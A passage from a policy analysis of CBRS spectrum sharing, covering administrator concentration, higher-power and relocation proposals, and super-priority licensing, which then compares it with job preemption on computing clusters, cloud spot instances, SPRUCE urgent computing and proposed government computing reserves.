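Federated's share has grown on either estimate. It had about three-quarters of the 423,016 radios in Muller's September 2025 count, or about 317,000, and gained some 80,000 over the next nine months. Its competitors together fell from about 106,000 to between 45,000 and 81,000. That total includes Google's radios, whose number Google hasn't published. Even if Google's customers divide evenly among the five remaining companies, Federated's share will rise.

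Tarazi also said that Federated had moved more than 180,000 devices over from other administrators. That is good evidence that customers can switch, and it is also how the market became so concentrated. The costs of the business also favor large administrators. An administrator has to complete years of testing, keep up with changes in the protection rules and pay for sensors or access to them, whether it serves ten thousand stations or four hundred thousand. If Calabrese is right that the margins are thin, a small administrator has trouble covering those costs and a new one has little reason to enter.

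### How much an administrator decides

An administrator has little discretion on the most sensitive questions. The common algorithm determines which stations must leave a radar's channel, and the rules determine the size of a PAL holder's contour. Federal staff test each system before it opens. Competing administrators hold the same station and grant records, so they could notice if a system let a favored customer exceed a limit. The records include both requested and granted power, so competitors could also check whether a system cut some stations' power more than others'.

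The free tier leaves more room for judgment. No binding formula divides the channels among GAA users, and an SAS can recommend a channel before the operator requests one. That advice doesn't appear in the exchanged records. If a port and a neighboring factory both want private networks, and the company that manages the SAS also built the port's network, it could steer the factory toward the crowded end of the band. The factory would have trouble detecting the bias. The rule against discrimination covers assignments, but enforcing it depends on someone finding evidence.

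Some administrators sell networks. Fierce Network's *Federated Wireless* page includes an April 2026 headline about a private 5G network that Federated powers for the US Marine Corps. Nokia advertises a complete private wireless system in its entry in the Wireless Innovation Forum's *FCC Spectrum Access System (SAS) Administrators*. Telecompaper's *Federated Wireless taps physical AI to maximise CBRS spectrum efficiencies* reports that Federated also sells software that plans and tunes customers' networks, using a model based on its coordination work. Its competitors could build something similar from the shared records, though without the measurements that Federated's customers send it. There is no public case of an administrator favoring its own network, but an outsider would be unlikely to find one because the test reports are confidential and the station records are closed.

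The coastal sensors give a large administrator more direct power over its rivals. An SAS without sensor coverage has to treat the coastal zones as active, which would make it nearly useless to operators there who need the lower channels. When the FCC (2023) approved RED, it noted that RED runs no sensors and relies on Key Bridge's. Google promises to keep its sensors running only until the shutdown. Unless another company takes them over, Federated and Key Bridge will be the main suppliers left. Federated advertises itself as the only administrator whose sensors cover every US coast. When the FCC wrote its 2024 proposal, sensor operators had no duty to serve competing SASs. The agency also did not consider competition when it approved a sensor's location, though a new sensor can restrict the stations around it. The FCC asked whether to change both policies.

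Requiring sensor owners to sell their data to any certified SAS would be a safeguard that adds little burden, because the companies already exchange far more detailed information about their customers' stations. The rule would need some control over the price, or an owner could comply while charging more than a small rival could pay.

Concentration also makes a technical failure more serious. In February 2023 Federated changed its software, and many stations unexpectedly lost their normal status for several hours, according to Cambium's account in Pingoru's *Cambium Networks incident*. Federated now advertises 99.999 percent availability on its *CBRS Migration* page, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A three-hour outage would use up 34 years of that allowance. If Federated's whole system failed today, more than four in five stations would be at risk, and those in the radar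 neighborhoods would stop within five minutes. Switching administrators takes too long to help during an outage.

The rules are least adequate for a departure by Federated. Google's customers can move to a company that already handles most of the band, but Federated's would have to register about 400,000 stations with four much smaller companies. Many customers on the coast would still depend on Federated's sensors, whichever company they chose. The FCC requires administrators to disclose material changes in their finances or ownership, which might give it some warning. It could also require administrators above a certain size to give longer notice and have a tested plan for transferring their stations and keeping their sensors running.

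## Proposals to raise power, move the band or sell a higher tier

The FCC can rewrite the rules that the administrators and their customers work under. In 2024 the agency asked whether base stations should be allowed to transmit at much higher power. AT&T proposed moving CBRS users to other frequencies, and the think tank ITIF suggested selling, in other bands, the kind of priority that the Navy has in CBRS. By early December 2026 the FCC had apparently adopted none of these ideas.

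### Higher power

The rules allow two classes of base station. Fierce Network's *CBRS advocates accuse mobile carriers of trying to amp it up* gives the power limits for these and for two proposed classes, C and D. The ranges below are calculated from those limits. The first range assumes that signals weaken with the square of distance, as in open air, and the second uses the fourth power, a rule of thumb for paths near the ground.

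| Class | Maximum power | Compared with B | Range compared with B, open air | Range compared with B, near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 1 watt | 0.02 times | 0.14 times | 0.4 times |
| B (current) | 50 watts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (proposed) | 1,585 watts | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.4 times |
| D (proposed) | 15,849 watts | 317 times | 18 times | 4.2 times |

The area where a station makes a channel unusable for others grows with the square of its range. If that area is 10 square kilometers for a Category B station, a Category D station's would be about 180 near the ground and more than 3,000 in open air. A PAL holder that switched to higher power would also get a larger protection contour under the current formula, so the SAS would have to keep free users off the channel across a wider area.

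The national carriers would gain the most from higher power, because they already own tall towers and use similar power in the bands on either side. Tom Power told the Technology Policy Institute panel that higher power on fewer towers could have covered more people at lower cost, particularly in rural areas. CTIA pointed out that a substantial majority of outdoor CBRS deployments are already authorized at the highest power allowed, and inferred that higher limits would help those deployments too.

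That inference holds for an isolated tower. If two neighbors share a channel and both raise their power 300-fold, each receiver gets 300 times as much signal and interference, so the links run no faster. The benefit would therefore go to operators without close neighbors and to whichever operator converted first. Raising a tower's power also doesn't improve its reception of signals from phones. Dish and a carriers' association asked the FCC to double the power limit for phones as well, but the FCC noted that SASs don't control phones directly.

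Andrew Clegg and Mark Gibson, engineers who helped build the Google and CommScope SASs, estimated the harm to existing users. Spectrum for the Future, a group led by cable companies, commissioned their study from Clegg's firm, Valo Analytica. The group released it on March 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponent Studies* (2026). According to Clegg's *Negative Impacts of High Power in the CBRS Band* (2026), he and Gibson wrote their own SAS software, which they called a shadow SAS. With help from Key Bridge, they ran it on the band's real deployment data, which covered more than 430,000 stations and over 1,000 operators.

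Clegg's slides report that converting 1.3 percent of the stations to high power, or about 5,600, would reduce the band's throughput by more than 3 terabits per second. Spectrum for the Future's *Negative Impacts of Higher-Power Operation on the Citizens Broadband Radio Service* warned that such a loss would slow networks "to a crawl". The loss averages only about 7 megabits per second per station across the band, but it would fall mostly on networks near the converted stations, at about 540 megabits per second for each conversion. The slides don't set the loss against the extra traffic or coverage that the converted stations would gain, so the figure measures harm to neighbors and not the net effect.

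The local cases are more informative. A single Category C or D station almost anywhere in metropolitan Miami could cut the network capacity of the city's international airport by nearly a third. The airport uses that network for tasks including baggage handling, video surveillance and passenger screening. Near Deere's plants in Illinois and Iowa, one such station on the same channel could cut throughput by a factor of 1,000. If the present −80 dBm limit stayed in force, it should keep such a station off the channels Deere bought, so this result presumably applies mainly to free channels. But Clegg found that interference from neighboring channels, which the limit doesn't cover, could also knock out Deere's licensed service.

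Amplex, an internet provider in northern Ohio, already has this problem because Canadian carriers use the same frequencies at about the power proposed for Categories C and D. Amplex has recorded interference from stations 58 to 220 kilometers away, and at some of its base stations as many as half the customers lose service. This is the best evidence in the study because it was observed rather than modeled. It may overstate what would happen inland, since Ohio's border with Canada runs through Lake Erie and radio signals often travel unusually far over water. A SAS could also move an American high-power station to another channel, which it can't do with a Canadian one.

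Higher power would also undo some of the relief that CBRS 2.0 gave to coastal users. If the 2024 method calculates a Category B station's signal at a radar as −158 dBm, a Category D station in its place would come out at −133 dBm, which is 11 dB over the limit for all stations combined. The SAS would have to remove it whenever a radar used its channel, and the neighborhoods around the DPAs would have to grow. The carriers could get stronger stations that radar interrupted more often.

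The SASs already set each station's power individually, so the FCC could allow higher power only where it would displace nobody. That would give the rural towers most of what Power proposes for them. But this rule would protect some free users from others merely because they arrived first.

### Moving CBRS to a lower band

In October 2024, AT&T, which won no PALs in 2020, proposed moving CBRS users down to 3.1 to 3.3 GHz, where they would have 200 MHz instead of 150, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T's bold new CBRS proposal isn't making friends*. The FCC would then auction their old band for licensed use at full power.

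CBRS sits between 100 MHz of licensed spectrum below and 280 MHz of C-band above. The attraction of combining all three is an unbroken 530 MHz block for faster service. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, told the FCC that the United States trails other countries in full-power licensed spectrum between 3 and 4 GHz, according to Fierce Network's *Here’s what people are saying about AT&T’s CBRS relocation plan*.

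At the price per MHz per person that bidders paid for the band just below, selling 150 MHz covering about 330 million people would also raise around $36 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for the PALs. This is only a rough estimate, because prices could fall as Congress puts more spectrum up for sale, and the government would probably have to compensate the PAL holders.

The plan's weak point is that moving the commercial users doesn't move the Navy's radars, so the buyers of an "exclusive" license would still have to work around them. Michael Calabrese of New America called the plan "a red herring" that wished away the Navy's need for the band, according to Communications Daily's *AT&T Proposes Significant Adjustments for CBRS and 3 GHz Band* (2024). The displaced users would also face large costs. Manufacturers had nearly 1,400 approved devices on the market by 2026, and operators would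 have to replace much of this equipment because it can't tune to the lower band. San Diego Gas & Electric, one of the first utilities to build a CBRS network, was open to the FCC considering the plan carefully but urged a "conservative approach".

ABI Research's *What Is Proposed by AT&T?* describes reports in May 2025 that the Defense Department supported the move. In July, Congress passed a budget law that effectively ruled out the lower band, which Calabrese says was done at the military's request. That is hard to reconcile with the reported support, unless officials disagreed among themselves or changed their minds. The law left AT&T's plan without a band to move CBRS users into. But it also ordered the auction of 800 MHz of spectrum and did not exempt CBRS, as Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reported. The FCC could still decide to sell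 the CBRS band, with no obvious place to put its users.

### Selling the Navy's rank

Carriers complain that CBRS is hardly sharing, because the Navy can use the band whenever and wherever it likes. In ITIF's *Sharing Without Daring*, Joe Kane observes that an exclusive licensee has the same freedom. He proposes that the FCC auction the top rank. A "super-priority" licensee would transmit at full power and preempt the PAL holders and free users below it, who could use the channels whenever the licensee left them idle.

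Kane proposes this for bands other than CBRS, because the benefits shrink as federal use of a band grows. He suggests starting with 12.7 to 13.25 GHz, where incumbents are easier to protect or move, and would consider the 7 and 8 GHz bands if the government cleared them. Carriers would get the certainty they want, and factories would still get small, cheap licenses, perhaps nested inside a carrier's larger area.

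The obvious objection is that PALs may be useful only because the Navy rarely preempts them, and a mobile carrier would use its rights much more. Kane replies that PAL holders have always had to accept preemption, so if the arrangement fails when the top user is busy, that is an argument against CBRS in general. But the value of a lower tier depends on how much the top tier leaves over. The Navy's legal rights are the same off Norfolk and in Nebraska, yet a free user in Nebraska gets far more out of the band. Aircraft carriers leave, while a mobile tower transmits at short intervals even at night so that phones can find it. Kane half concedes this when he chooses 13 GHz partly because signals there travel less far, which makes constant wide coverage less likely.

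Kane also addresses the opposite worry, that the FCC would back down when sympathetic users complained about being preempted. Wi-Fi users have no legal protection from interference, yet they delayed a mobile technology that carriers wanted to run on the same frequencies. Airlines delayed use of the C-band over interference with aircraft instruments. He argues that a new band would avoid this because everyone's rights would date from the same day and nobody could claim surprise.

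Experience with CBRS partly supports his view. Its free users accepted from the start that radar could displace them, and they haven't campaigned against the Navy's priority. But they have fought changes to the other rules, although those weren't guaranteed either. In a band with super-priority licenses, the dispute might start when the licensee finally built its network after years of light use.

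### The position at the end of 2026

Comments on the 2024 rulemaking closed late that year, and the rulemaking was still pending in May 2026. In September, an adviser to the FCC's chairman said the agency hoped to auction 7.125 to 7.4 GHz, 1.675 to 1.695 GHz and 2.7 to 2.8 GHz in 2027, according to *FCC Adviser Says More Spectrum Auction NPRMs Coming Soon* (Keith, 2026). CBRS was not among those bands. In October, CBRS supporters still feared higher power or an auction, Neenan reported.

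Asked about CBRS in November 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that the upper C-band had "taken up all the bandwidth". Commissioner Anna Gomez said she had seen no proposal on CBRS and would worry about the effect of one on competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Takes Step Toward Upper C-band Auction* (2025). Arpan Sura, the adviser who named the 2027 bands, told the February 2026 panel that the agency had "more immediate goals".

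Whether CBRS stays out of the auctions depends partly on how much spectrum the government can find elsewhere. In June 2026 Carr announced a plan to sell 160 MHz of the upper C-band (FCC, *Chairman Carr Announces Plan for a Big Auction of 160 MHz*, 2026). NTIA is due to publish a study on December 10 about clearing 275 MHz near 7 GHz (Neenan, *NTIA to Release 7 GHz Study at Dec. 10 Event in Washington*, 2026). It has also identified 5 MHz near 1.6 GHz and suggested that 400 MHz might come from the 4.4 GHz band (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Clears Remaining 4.4 GigaHertz Study Plans*). With 100 MHz at 2.7 GHz, the total would be 940 MHz, enough to meet the 800 MHz target without CBRS.

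Nearly half of that total comes from the 4.4 GHz band, where the Defense Department is one of the two biggest users. If the department kept the band, the other sources would come to 540 MHz, and the 150 MHz of CBRS would look much more tempting. Carr's plan adds to the temptation because it would treat everything from 3.70 GHz, where CBRS ends, to 4.14 GHz as one high-power "super-band".

### Reliance without rights

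The FCC told anyone who wanted higher power to analyze its effect on operations deployed "in reliance on the current rules". Free users would have little legal basis to complain if the band became less useful to them, but their investments have become one of the main arguments against changing it. Lujan and Fischer asked the FCC to reject any change that would "squeeze out" users or move them to another band. Power, who thinks the band was in the wrong place from the start, acknowledged that existing users had reliance interests.

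Use-or-share helped create this situation, because each school network or rural tower built on idle channels made those channels harder to reassign. In 2015 the FCC had refused to start with licensed users alone because they might never let a free tier in, but by 2024 free users were helping to keep full-power licensees out.

PAL holders have a stronger claim, since they paid for ten-year licenses under a known power limit. The analyst Dean Bubley warned in *The Danger of High-Power CBRS Proposals* that changing such rights a few years after a sale could make bidders trust the next auction less. But PAL holders disagree among themselves. The three cable companies among the top five bidders spent more than $1.1 billion on licenses for low-power networks, and a cable-led group paid for the Valo study. Dish, which bought the most licenses, asked for higher-power phones. New America's Open Technology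 Institute (OTI, 2024) told the FCC that far more commenters opposed higher power than supported it, but this partly reflected who had built under the existing limits.

Hardly anyone has challenged the Navy's place at the top. The FCC said it would need to coordinate any change affecting federal users with NTIA and the Defense Department, which gives the military a say that no commercial user has. The free users' influence is less certain. The Technology Policy Institute's summary attributes the failure of the relocation plan partly to the cost and disruption for existing users, but Congress had also made the destination band unavailable, and the FCC was short of time. The agency has overridden existing users' reliance on this band before, when it made the older broadband providers above 3650 MHz convert to CBRS, though most of them could stay on the same frequencies.

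## Preemption on shared computers

Preemption is older on computers than in the CBRS band. Beckman, Nadella and colleagues wrote in *SPRUCE* that operators of early supercomputers routinely suspended long jobs so that short ones could finish quickly. Most later supercomputers lacked that feature, and today a preempted job often loses some of its work. The amount depends on how the job saves its progress and how much warning it gets.

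### Queues, ranks and quotas

A cluster is a group of computers that many people share. Users submit jobs, stating how many machines and how much time each one needs, and software called a scheduler decides which job runs where. Jobs that don't fit wait in a queue. Each job has a priority level, which determines its place in the queue and sometimes lets it displace a running job. A quota limits how much of the cluster a person or team may claim, because otherwise everyone would have a reason to mark their work urgent.

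Google engineers described such a system in a 2015 paper on Borg, the scheduler for the company's own data centers. Borg sorted jobs into four priority bands: monitoring, production, batch and best effort. A job could displace one in a lower band, but production jobs could not displace one another, a rule meant to prevent chain reactions in which each displaced job pushed out another ranked slightly below it. Google allocated only as much production quota as its machines could supply, while anyone could submit unlimited work at the lowest priority to use whatever capacity was left. CBRS is similar, with a fixed number of PALs in its middle tier and open access to the remaining spectrum in its bottom tier.

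Many universities and national laboratories use Slurm, an open-source scheduler. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, explains in its *Preemption* documentation how an administrator groups machines into partitions and gives each partition a priority tier. A machine can belong to several partitions. Slurm considers jobs in the highest tier first. Preemption is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, higher-tier jobs can take machines from lower-tier ones.

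DESY, a German research center that operates particle accelerators, ranks its partitions so that research groups come before general users. Jobs in the shared partitions run until a group with its own partition needs the machines. The partitions for the European XFEL, an X-ray laser, are also ranked among themselves. Jobs in "xfel-op" can displace those in "xfel-sim", which can displace those in "xfel-guest", and all three can displace jobs in the shared partitions.

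### What happens to the displaced job

Slurm can cancel a displaced job, return it to the queue, or suspend it until the higher-ranked job finishes. In SchedMD's example of suspension, five one-machine jobs fill a five-machine cluster when a high-priority job that needs three machines arrives. Slurm suspends three of the jobs, which later resume where they stopped.

Suspension preserves a job's work but leaves the job in the machine's memory. This is a serious drawback for AI training, which tends to fill accelerator memory and would leave little room for the incoming job. Beckman and colleagues warned that a suspended job may fail if its network connections time out, and that a machine crash would destroy both the suspended job and the one that displaced it.

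Long jobs therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of their state. An AI training job mainly saves the model's parameters and the running statistics used to update them. If the scheduler kills the job, the job can restart from the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since then.

Slurm can also give a job time to save its state before killing it, but the default grace time is zero. Another setting guarantees each job a minimum run time before a higher-ranked job can displace it. A CBRS grant has no such minimum.

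To choose which jobs to stop, Slurm lists the candidates by quality-of-service rank, by partition rank and size (with smaller jobs first), or by start time. It then simulates removing them one by one until the new job fits. Suppose the new job needs eight machines and the candidates occupy two, four and eight. Working down the list would remove all three, so Slurm repeats the test with the largest job first and stops only that one. None of these orderings depends on when a job last saved its progress, so Slurm could kill a job that is about to write a checkpoint and spare one that has just finished writing one.

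Preemption can also delay the urgent job. Staff at MIT's SuperCloud cluster tried automatic preemption for jobs whose users were waiting at their screens. According to *Best of Both Worlds* (2020), scheduling took so much longer than usual that they judged the method unsuitable for their production systems.

### Interruptible capacity in the cloud

Cloud companies sell similar ranks of access. A customer who reserves capacity pays for it whether or not they use it. An on-demand customer pays only for the time they use, but there may be no machines free. The cheapest option, usually called spot, gives customers spare machines that the provider can take back. AWS's *Taking Advantage of Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Interruption Notices* describes interruption as the only difference between spot and on-demand machines. Microsoft sells idle standard machines as spot machines until a customer with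 a reservation reclaims them, which is a paid version of use-or-share.

The notice periods below come from AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* and Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*.

| Type of machine | Notice before it stops | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS spot | 2 minutes | Best effort; hibernation begins immediately |
| Google Cloud spot, default | Up to 30 seconds | Best effort |
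| Google Cloud spot, longer notice | 2 minutes, then up to 30 seconds to shut down | Optional feature, still in preview |
| Microsoft Azure spot | Up to 30 seconds | Microsoft attempts to deliver the notice |
| Google Cloud standard machine with GPUs | 1 hour | Not a spot machine, so no spot discount |

AWS may also send an earlier signal that a machine is at elevated risk of interruption, but its *EC2 instance rebalance recommendations* says this signal sometimes arrives no earlier than the two-minute notice. Google describes the probability of preemption as generally low but offers no service guarantee for spot machines. Its customers can't find out why they lost a particular machine, just as a CBRS operator sees only that it has lost a channel.

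In return, Google gives discounts of up to 91 percent. At the full discount, a customer who wasted half of the machine time would pay 18 percent of the on-demand price per useful hour. That is a good bargain for work without a deadline, but it doesn't help someone who needs a result by tomorrow morning and can't get the machines back.

### The cost of an interruption

Suppose a training job runs on 10,000 accelerators and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. An interruption can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys 15 minutes of work. If restarting takes 10 minutes, the cost is:

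10,000 accelerators × 25 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 4,170 accelerator-hours

One accelerator would need almost six months to do that much work. This excludes any time the job spends waiting for machines to become free again.

Checkpointing more often reduces the loss from each interruption, but saving takes time too. Let *C* be the time needed to save a checkpoint, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the average time between interruptions. If the job pauses while saving, it spends about *C*/*T* of its time on checkpoints. It also repeats half an interval of work once in every period *M*, which takes about *T*/(2*M*) of its time. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

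*T* = √(2*CM*)

John Young published this approximation in 1974 and John Daly refined it in 2006. For a job that takes 5 minutes to save and is interrupted once every 24 hours (1,440 minutes), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes.

The next table applies the rule to the 10,000-accelerator job, which has 240,000 accelerator-hours available each day. All costs are in accelerator-hours per day.

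| Checkpoint interval | Saving | Repeating lost work | Restarting | Total | Share of the day's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40,000 | 2,500 | 1,670 | 44,170 | 18% |
| 120 minutes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,670 | 21,670 | 9% |
| 480 minutes | 2,500 | 40,000 | 1,670 | 44,170 | 18% |

With the best checkpoint interval, each interruption wastes about 11,670 accelerator-hours, nearly three times as much as with 30-minute checkpoints, but the total wasted per day is half as large. Saving every 30 minutes would be best for this job only if interruptions came every 90 minutes, or if a save took about 19 seconds.

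At the best interval, a job loses √(2*C*/*M*) of its time to saving and repeating work, so doubling the interruptions raises the loss by only about 41 percent. Large clusters also break down on their own. If a job already has one hardware failure a day, it loses 8.3 percent of its time this way, and adding one preemption a day raises that to 11.8 percent. Counting restarts, the daily preemption adds a loss of about 4 percent of the job's time, less than half of what one would estimate from the table.

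Taking only part of a job's capacity can be more wasteful. The accelerators in a large training job usually work in step, so removing 500 of them stops the other 9,500 unless the software can reorganize the job to run on fewer. An urgent job using 500 accelerators for two hours would consume 1,000 accelerator-hours, while the training job would lose more than four times that from the interruption. Taking the same 500 accelerators from several small jobs would usually destroy much less work. In CBRS, by contrast, a SAS can stop one base station from transmitting while the rest of the network keeps working.

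### What advance notice saves

If the notice is longer than the time needed to save a checkpoint, the job can write a final one and lose no work. The 10,000-accelerator job then loses only the time for a 5-minute save and a 10-minute restart, or 2,500 accelerator-hours. That is 40 percent less than it loses in an unannounced interruption with checkpoints every 30 minutes, and 79 percent less than with checkpoints every 120 minutes.

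Advance notice of preemption helps only if a job has time to finish saving its checkpoint, because a half-written one is useless. A job that needs five minutes to save gains nothing from a two-minute notice. The 300 seconds that the CBRS rules allow for clearing a radar's channel would be just enough.

With an hour's notice, the job could keep training for 55 minutes before it saved. The accelerators would stay busy throughout, so a long notice period wastes little computing, but the urgent user has to wait. An hour would be a third of the time available for a flood forecast due in three hours. The notice period would cause no delay if the urgent user had booked the machines a week earlier.

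### Training and live services

Serving means running a trained model to answer requests, and a provider can't postpone it the way it can postpone training. A training job that stops for two hours finishes at least two hours later, but a chatbot's users get no answers while it is stopped, and a checkpoint can't make up for that.

Serving tolerates small losses better than training because a service runs many copies of a model, and each copy answers separate requests. AWS's advice on interruptions includes saving a job's state, which suits training, and detaching a machine from the load balancer, which distributes incoming requests. A short notice may give the machine enough time to finish the answers it has started while new requests go to other machines.

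Whether users of a live service notice preemption depends on the service's spare capacity. Suppose 100 machines can each handle 50 requests a second, and demand is 4,000 a second. The service can lose 20 machines and still keep up. If it loses 30, capacity falls to 3,500 and one request in eight has to wait or fail. Preempting a large training job may waste more accelerator-hours than taking those 30 machines, but only the training job can make up the loss later. An operator that needs a lot of capacity quickly should therefore take it from training first, and from live services only up to their spare capacity.

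### SPRUCE and its right-of-way tokens

Some simulations are useful only if they finish before a disaster does its damage. For example, a model of airborne chemicals from a ruptured rail car has to finish in time to guide the evacuation. Gibb, Nash and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Technologies Required for Fusing HPC and Real-Time Data* why few agencies buy a supercomputer for such work. Weather centers run forecasts constantly and can keep a machine busy, but one reserved for wildfires or earthquakes would be idle most of the time and could be too small if two disasters struck at once.

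SPRUCE, the Special Priority and Urgent Computing Environment, was an attempt to borrow capacity from existing machines instead. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built it for TeraGrid, a network of supercomputers at US universities and laboratories. They demonstrated it at a conference in 2006 with a hypothetical weather emergency, according to Argonne's *New computer software enables rapid response to time-critical emergencies*.

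Users got priority with a "right-of-way token", a 16-character code modeled on the cards that let hospital and emergency officials place priority phone calls when the lines are jammed. Each computing center's administrators could issue tokens for their own machines, and TeraGrid's coordinating group could issue tokens that worked at several centers. A token specified the eligible machines, the highest urgency its holder could request, an expiration date and the length of a session, typically 4 to 24 hours. The leader of each scientific team chose senior staff to hold the tokens and decide when an emergency justified using one.

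Entering the code on a website started the session and let the holder name colleagues who could submit urgent jobs. They still needed ordinary accounts on the machines. Each urgent job carried a label of yellow, orange or red, and the center's software checked with the SPRUCE server that the token covered that person, machine and urgency. Administrators could revoke a token if its holder misused it. Nobody could submit an urgent job while the server was down.

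The token gave its holder permission to ask for priority, but each center decided what priority meant. Beckman and colleagues described four possible responses:

| Center's response | When the urgent job starts | Effect on running jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Put it next in the queue | When enough running jobs finish, possibly hours or days later | None |
| Suspend running jobs | Almost immediately | They resume later, though some may fail |
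| Force running jobs to save, then stop | After the save, which could take 30 minutes or more on large systems | They restart from the checkpoint |
| Kill running jobs | Often within minutes | They lose unsaved work |

Beckman, Beschastnikh and colleagues reported in *Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing* that the University of Chicago and Argonne gave each of the three labels its own meaning on one cluster. Yellow raised a job's priority, orange put it next in the queue, and red let it displace running jobs. Because their jobs could be displaced, ordinary users paid 90 percent of the standard rate. The SPRUCE team also considered giving displaced users a coupon to return to the front of the queue, which would have limited their delay to roughly the length of the emergency job.

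In May and June 2007, the LEAD weather project used SPRUCE for severe-storm forecasts on the Chicago and Argonne machines. LEAD received a limited number of tokens for the tornado season, and its software activated them automatically when it found certain warnings in the National Weather Service's advisories.

Leong, in a doctoral dissertation on urgent computing, found that only one provider in SPRUCE ever supported preemption, because the others' usage policies didn't let them pause or delete running jobs. Most gave emergency jobs only the next place in the queue, where they could wait for hours. A group forecasting storm surges in North Carolina started with SPRUCE, then switched to a dedicated computer. By the time TeraGrid was ending, none of its machines supported preemption. *NSF launches new cyberinfrastructure project to succeed TeraGrid* (2011) announced its replacement, XSEDE,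 that July.

A 2009 redesign of the Globus Toolkit, a program for submitting jobs to distant machines, also hurt the project by removing services that SPRUCE needed. Mach (2014) fixed this in a bachelor's thesis, *Urgent Computing in a Grid Environment using Globus Toolkit 5 and SPRUCE*, by adapting the system to the newer version. Changing the centers' policies was harder. Beckman and colleagues had pointed out that US funding agencies judged centers on how fully they used their machines and how much computing they delivered per dollar. A center that accepted urgent jobs risked lower scores and angry users, while most of the benefit went to people outside it.

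Leong tried to answer that objection by estimating the cost of preemption on SuperMUC, a large German supercomputer, and found it insignificant compared with the economic losses from recent disasters. The comparison is a bit too favorable to preemption, because even a perfect flood forecast prevents only part of the damage. Still, the gap is large enough that preventing a small fraction of the loss could justify the interruption. This leaves open who should compensate the center and the displaced users.

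Preemption has been easier to arrange when one institution controls both the computer and the urgent work. Argonne National Laboratory has put preemptible queues on Polaris, a supercomputer launched in 2022, so that scientists at its X-ray facility can analyze data while an experiment is running. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory combines reservations with preemptible jobs that fill the gaps. According to *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022), this was working well at relatively small scales, but the laboratory was unsure whether it would work for urgent jobs that needed a large part of the machine. It also had not settled how staff would choose which experiments to refuse if an unpredictable event, such as a nearby supernova, meant that several needed the computer at once.

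## Government claims on private computing

Argonne can rank jobs on Polaris as it likes because it runs the machine. Private companies own most AI accelerators, so a government that wants to use them ahead of other customers has to persuade the owners, pay for capacity in advance, or invoke a law that forces them to sell. US officials have used or proposed each of these since 2020.

### Volunteers in a pandemic

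In March 2020, federal agencies, companies and universities began pooling their supercomputers for coronavirus research. By October 2021, their COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium had 43 members from many countries and a combined capacity of more than 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion arithmetic operations per second. These figures come from *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a plan by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal research policy.

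Scientists applied through a single portal. Reviewers assessed each proposal, and the consortium matched the successful ones to suitable machines. It set up this process within a week by borrowing the system that the National Science Foundation (NSF) already used for research proposals. By October 2021, it had reviewed more than 180 proposals, and over 100 projects were running or complete. The projects covered the structure and spread of the virus, possible drugs and vaccines, and the delivery of medical supplies. In describing them, the council names no drug or policy decision that came from the work, so the project count is better evidence of activity than of benefit.

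The members supplied computing without signing formal partnership agreements. This let the consortium start quickly, but because no one had settled who would own the results, it accepted only research that scientists could publish openly. That rule excluded much of the commercial work on treatments and patient care, and most users were university groups. The council also concluded that the consortium should have involved the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention earlier.

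The council acknowledged that the shift to pandemic research delayed the projects of scientists already using the machines, but it didn't estimate by how much. SPRUCE's computing centers had mostly refused to let urgent jobs displace ordinary ones, while the consortium's members chose to divert capacity. The consortium's task was also easier, because a pandemic lasts for months, which leaves time to review proposals, whereas a model of a chemical leak is useless after a day.

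### The reserve that the council proposed

The council wanted a standing version of the consortium, a National Strategic Computing Reserve for hurricanes, chemical spills, pandemics and other crises. It compared the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a program through which the US military can call on commercial airliners. Activation would work as follows:

1. A program office and its partners write criteria in advance for starting and ending an activation.
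2. When a crisis meets the criteria, the office begins the approval process. In a crisis that nobody planned for, it can still ask for activation.
3. A separate federal body, which oversees the reserve, approves the activation.
4. Researchers submit proposals, and the office matches the approved ones to computers.

People decide at each step, whereas CBRS sensors trigger an activation automatically. The council proposed at least one exercise a year so that staff would know the procedure before an emergency.

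The council estimated that the program office and the software platform would cost $2 million a year each. Capacity would cost much more. To make sure enough is available in a crisis, the council recommended that agencies increase their computing spending by 20 percent. An agency that spends $500 million a year would add $100 million.

The owner's normal users would have the extra capacity between emergencies, and in return the owner would commit a much larger part of the system during an emergency. Suppose a center has 1,000 machines, the government pays for 200 more, and the center has to give up 600 whenever the reserve is active. Ordinary users then have 1,200 machines in normal times and 600 in an emergency. On average they have more than the original 1,000 if the reserve is active less than a third of the time. The consortium had been running for 19 months when the council published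 its plan, which is 32 percent of a supercomputer's typical life of about five years. The consortium probably didn't take half of every member's capacity, but a long crisis could use up most of the benefit to the owner.

Seven organizations and individuals had answered the government's request for ideas. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, argued that a provider should not be able to opt out once its machines matched an identified need. It also warned that an emergency might disable the reserve's own computers, much as hurricanes cut off the coastal sensors. A reserve spread across several regions would be less vulnerable.

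The government has since set up a pilot office. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on networking and information technology, lists the Defense and Energy departments, the Army, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF among the office's members. The list includes no cloud companies and none of the disaster agencies that would use the results. The office's listed activities are a report on a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and a two-day workshop in March 2025. NITRD still describes the office as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to rapid access, which suggests there is no reserve to activate yet.

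### OpenAI's case for "strategic compute"

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the four party leaders in Congress on May 26 about a shortage of what he called strategic compute, meaning a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centers, energy infrastructure and technical staff that the government could use to run the most advanced AI models. He wrote that this supply should be secure, under government control and "refreshable", which presumably means that newer chips would replace the old ones.

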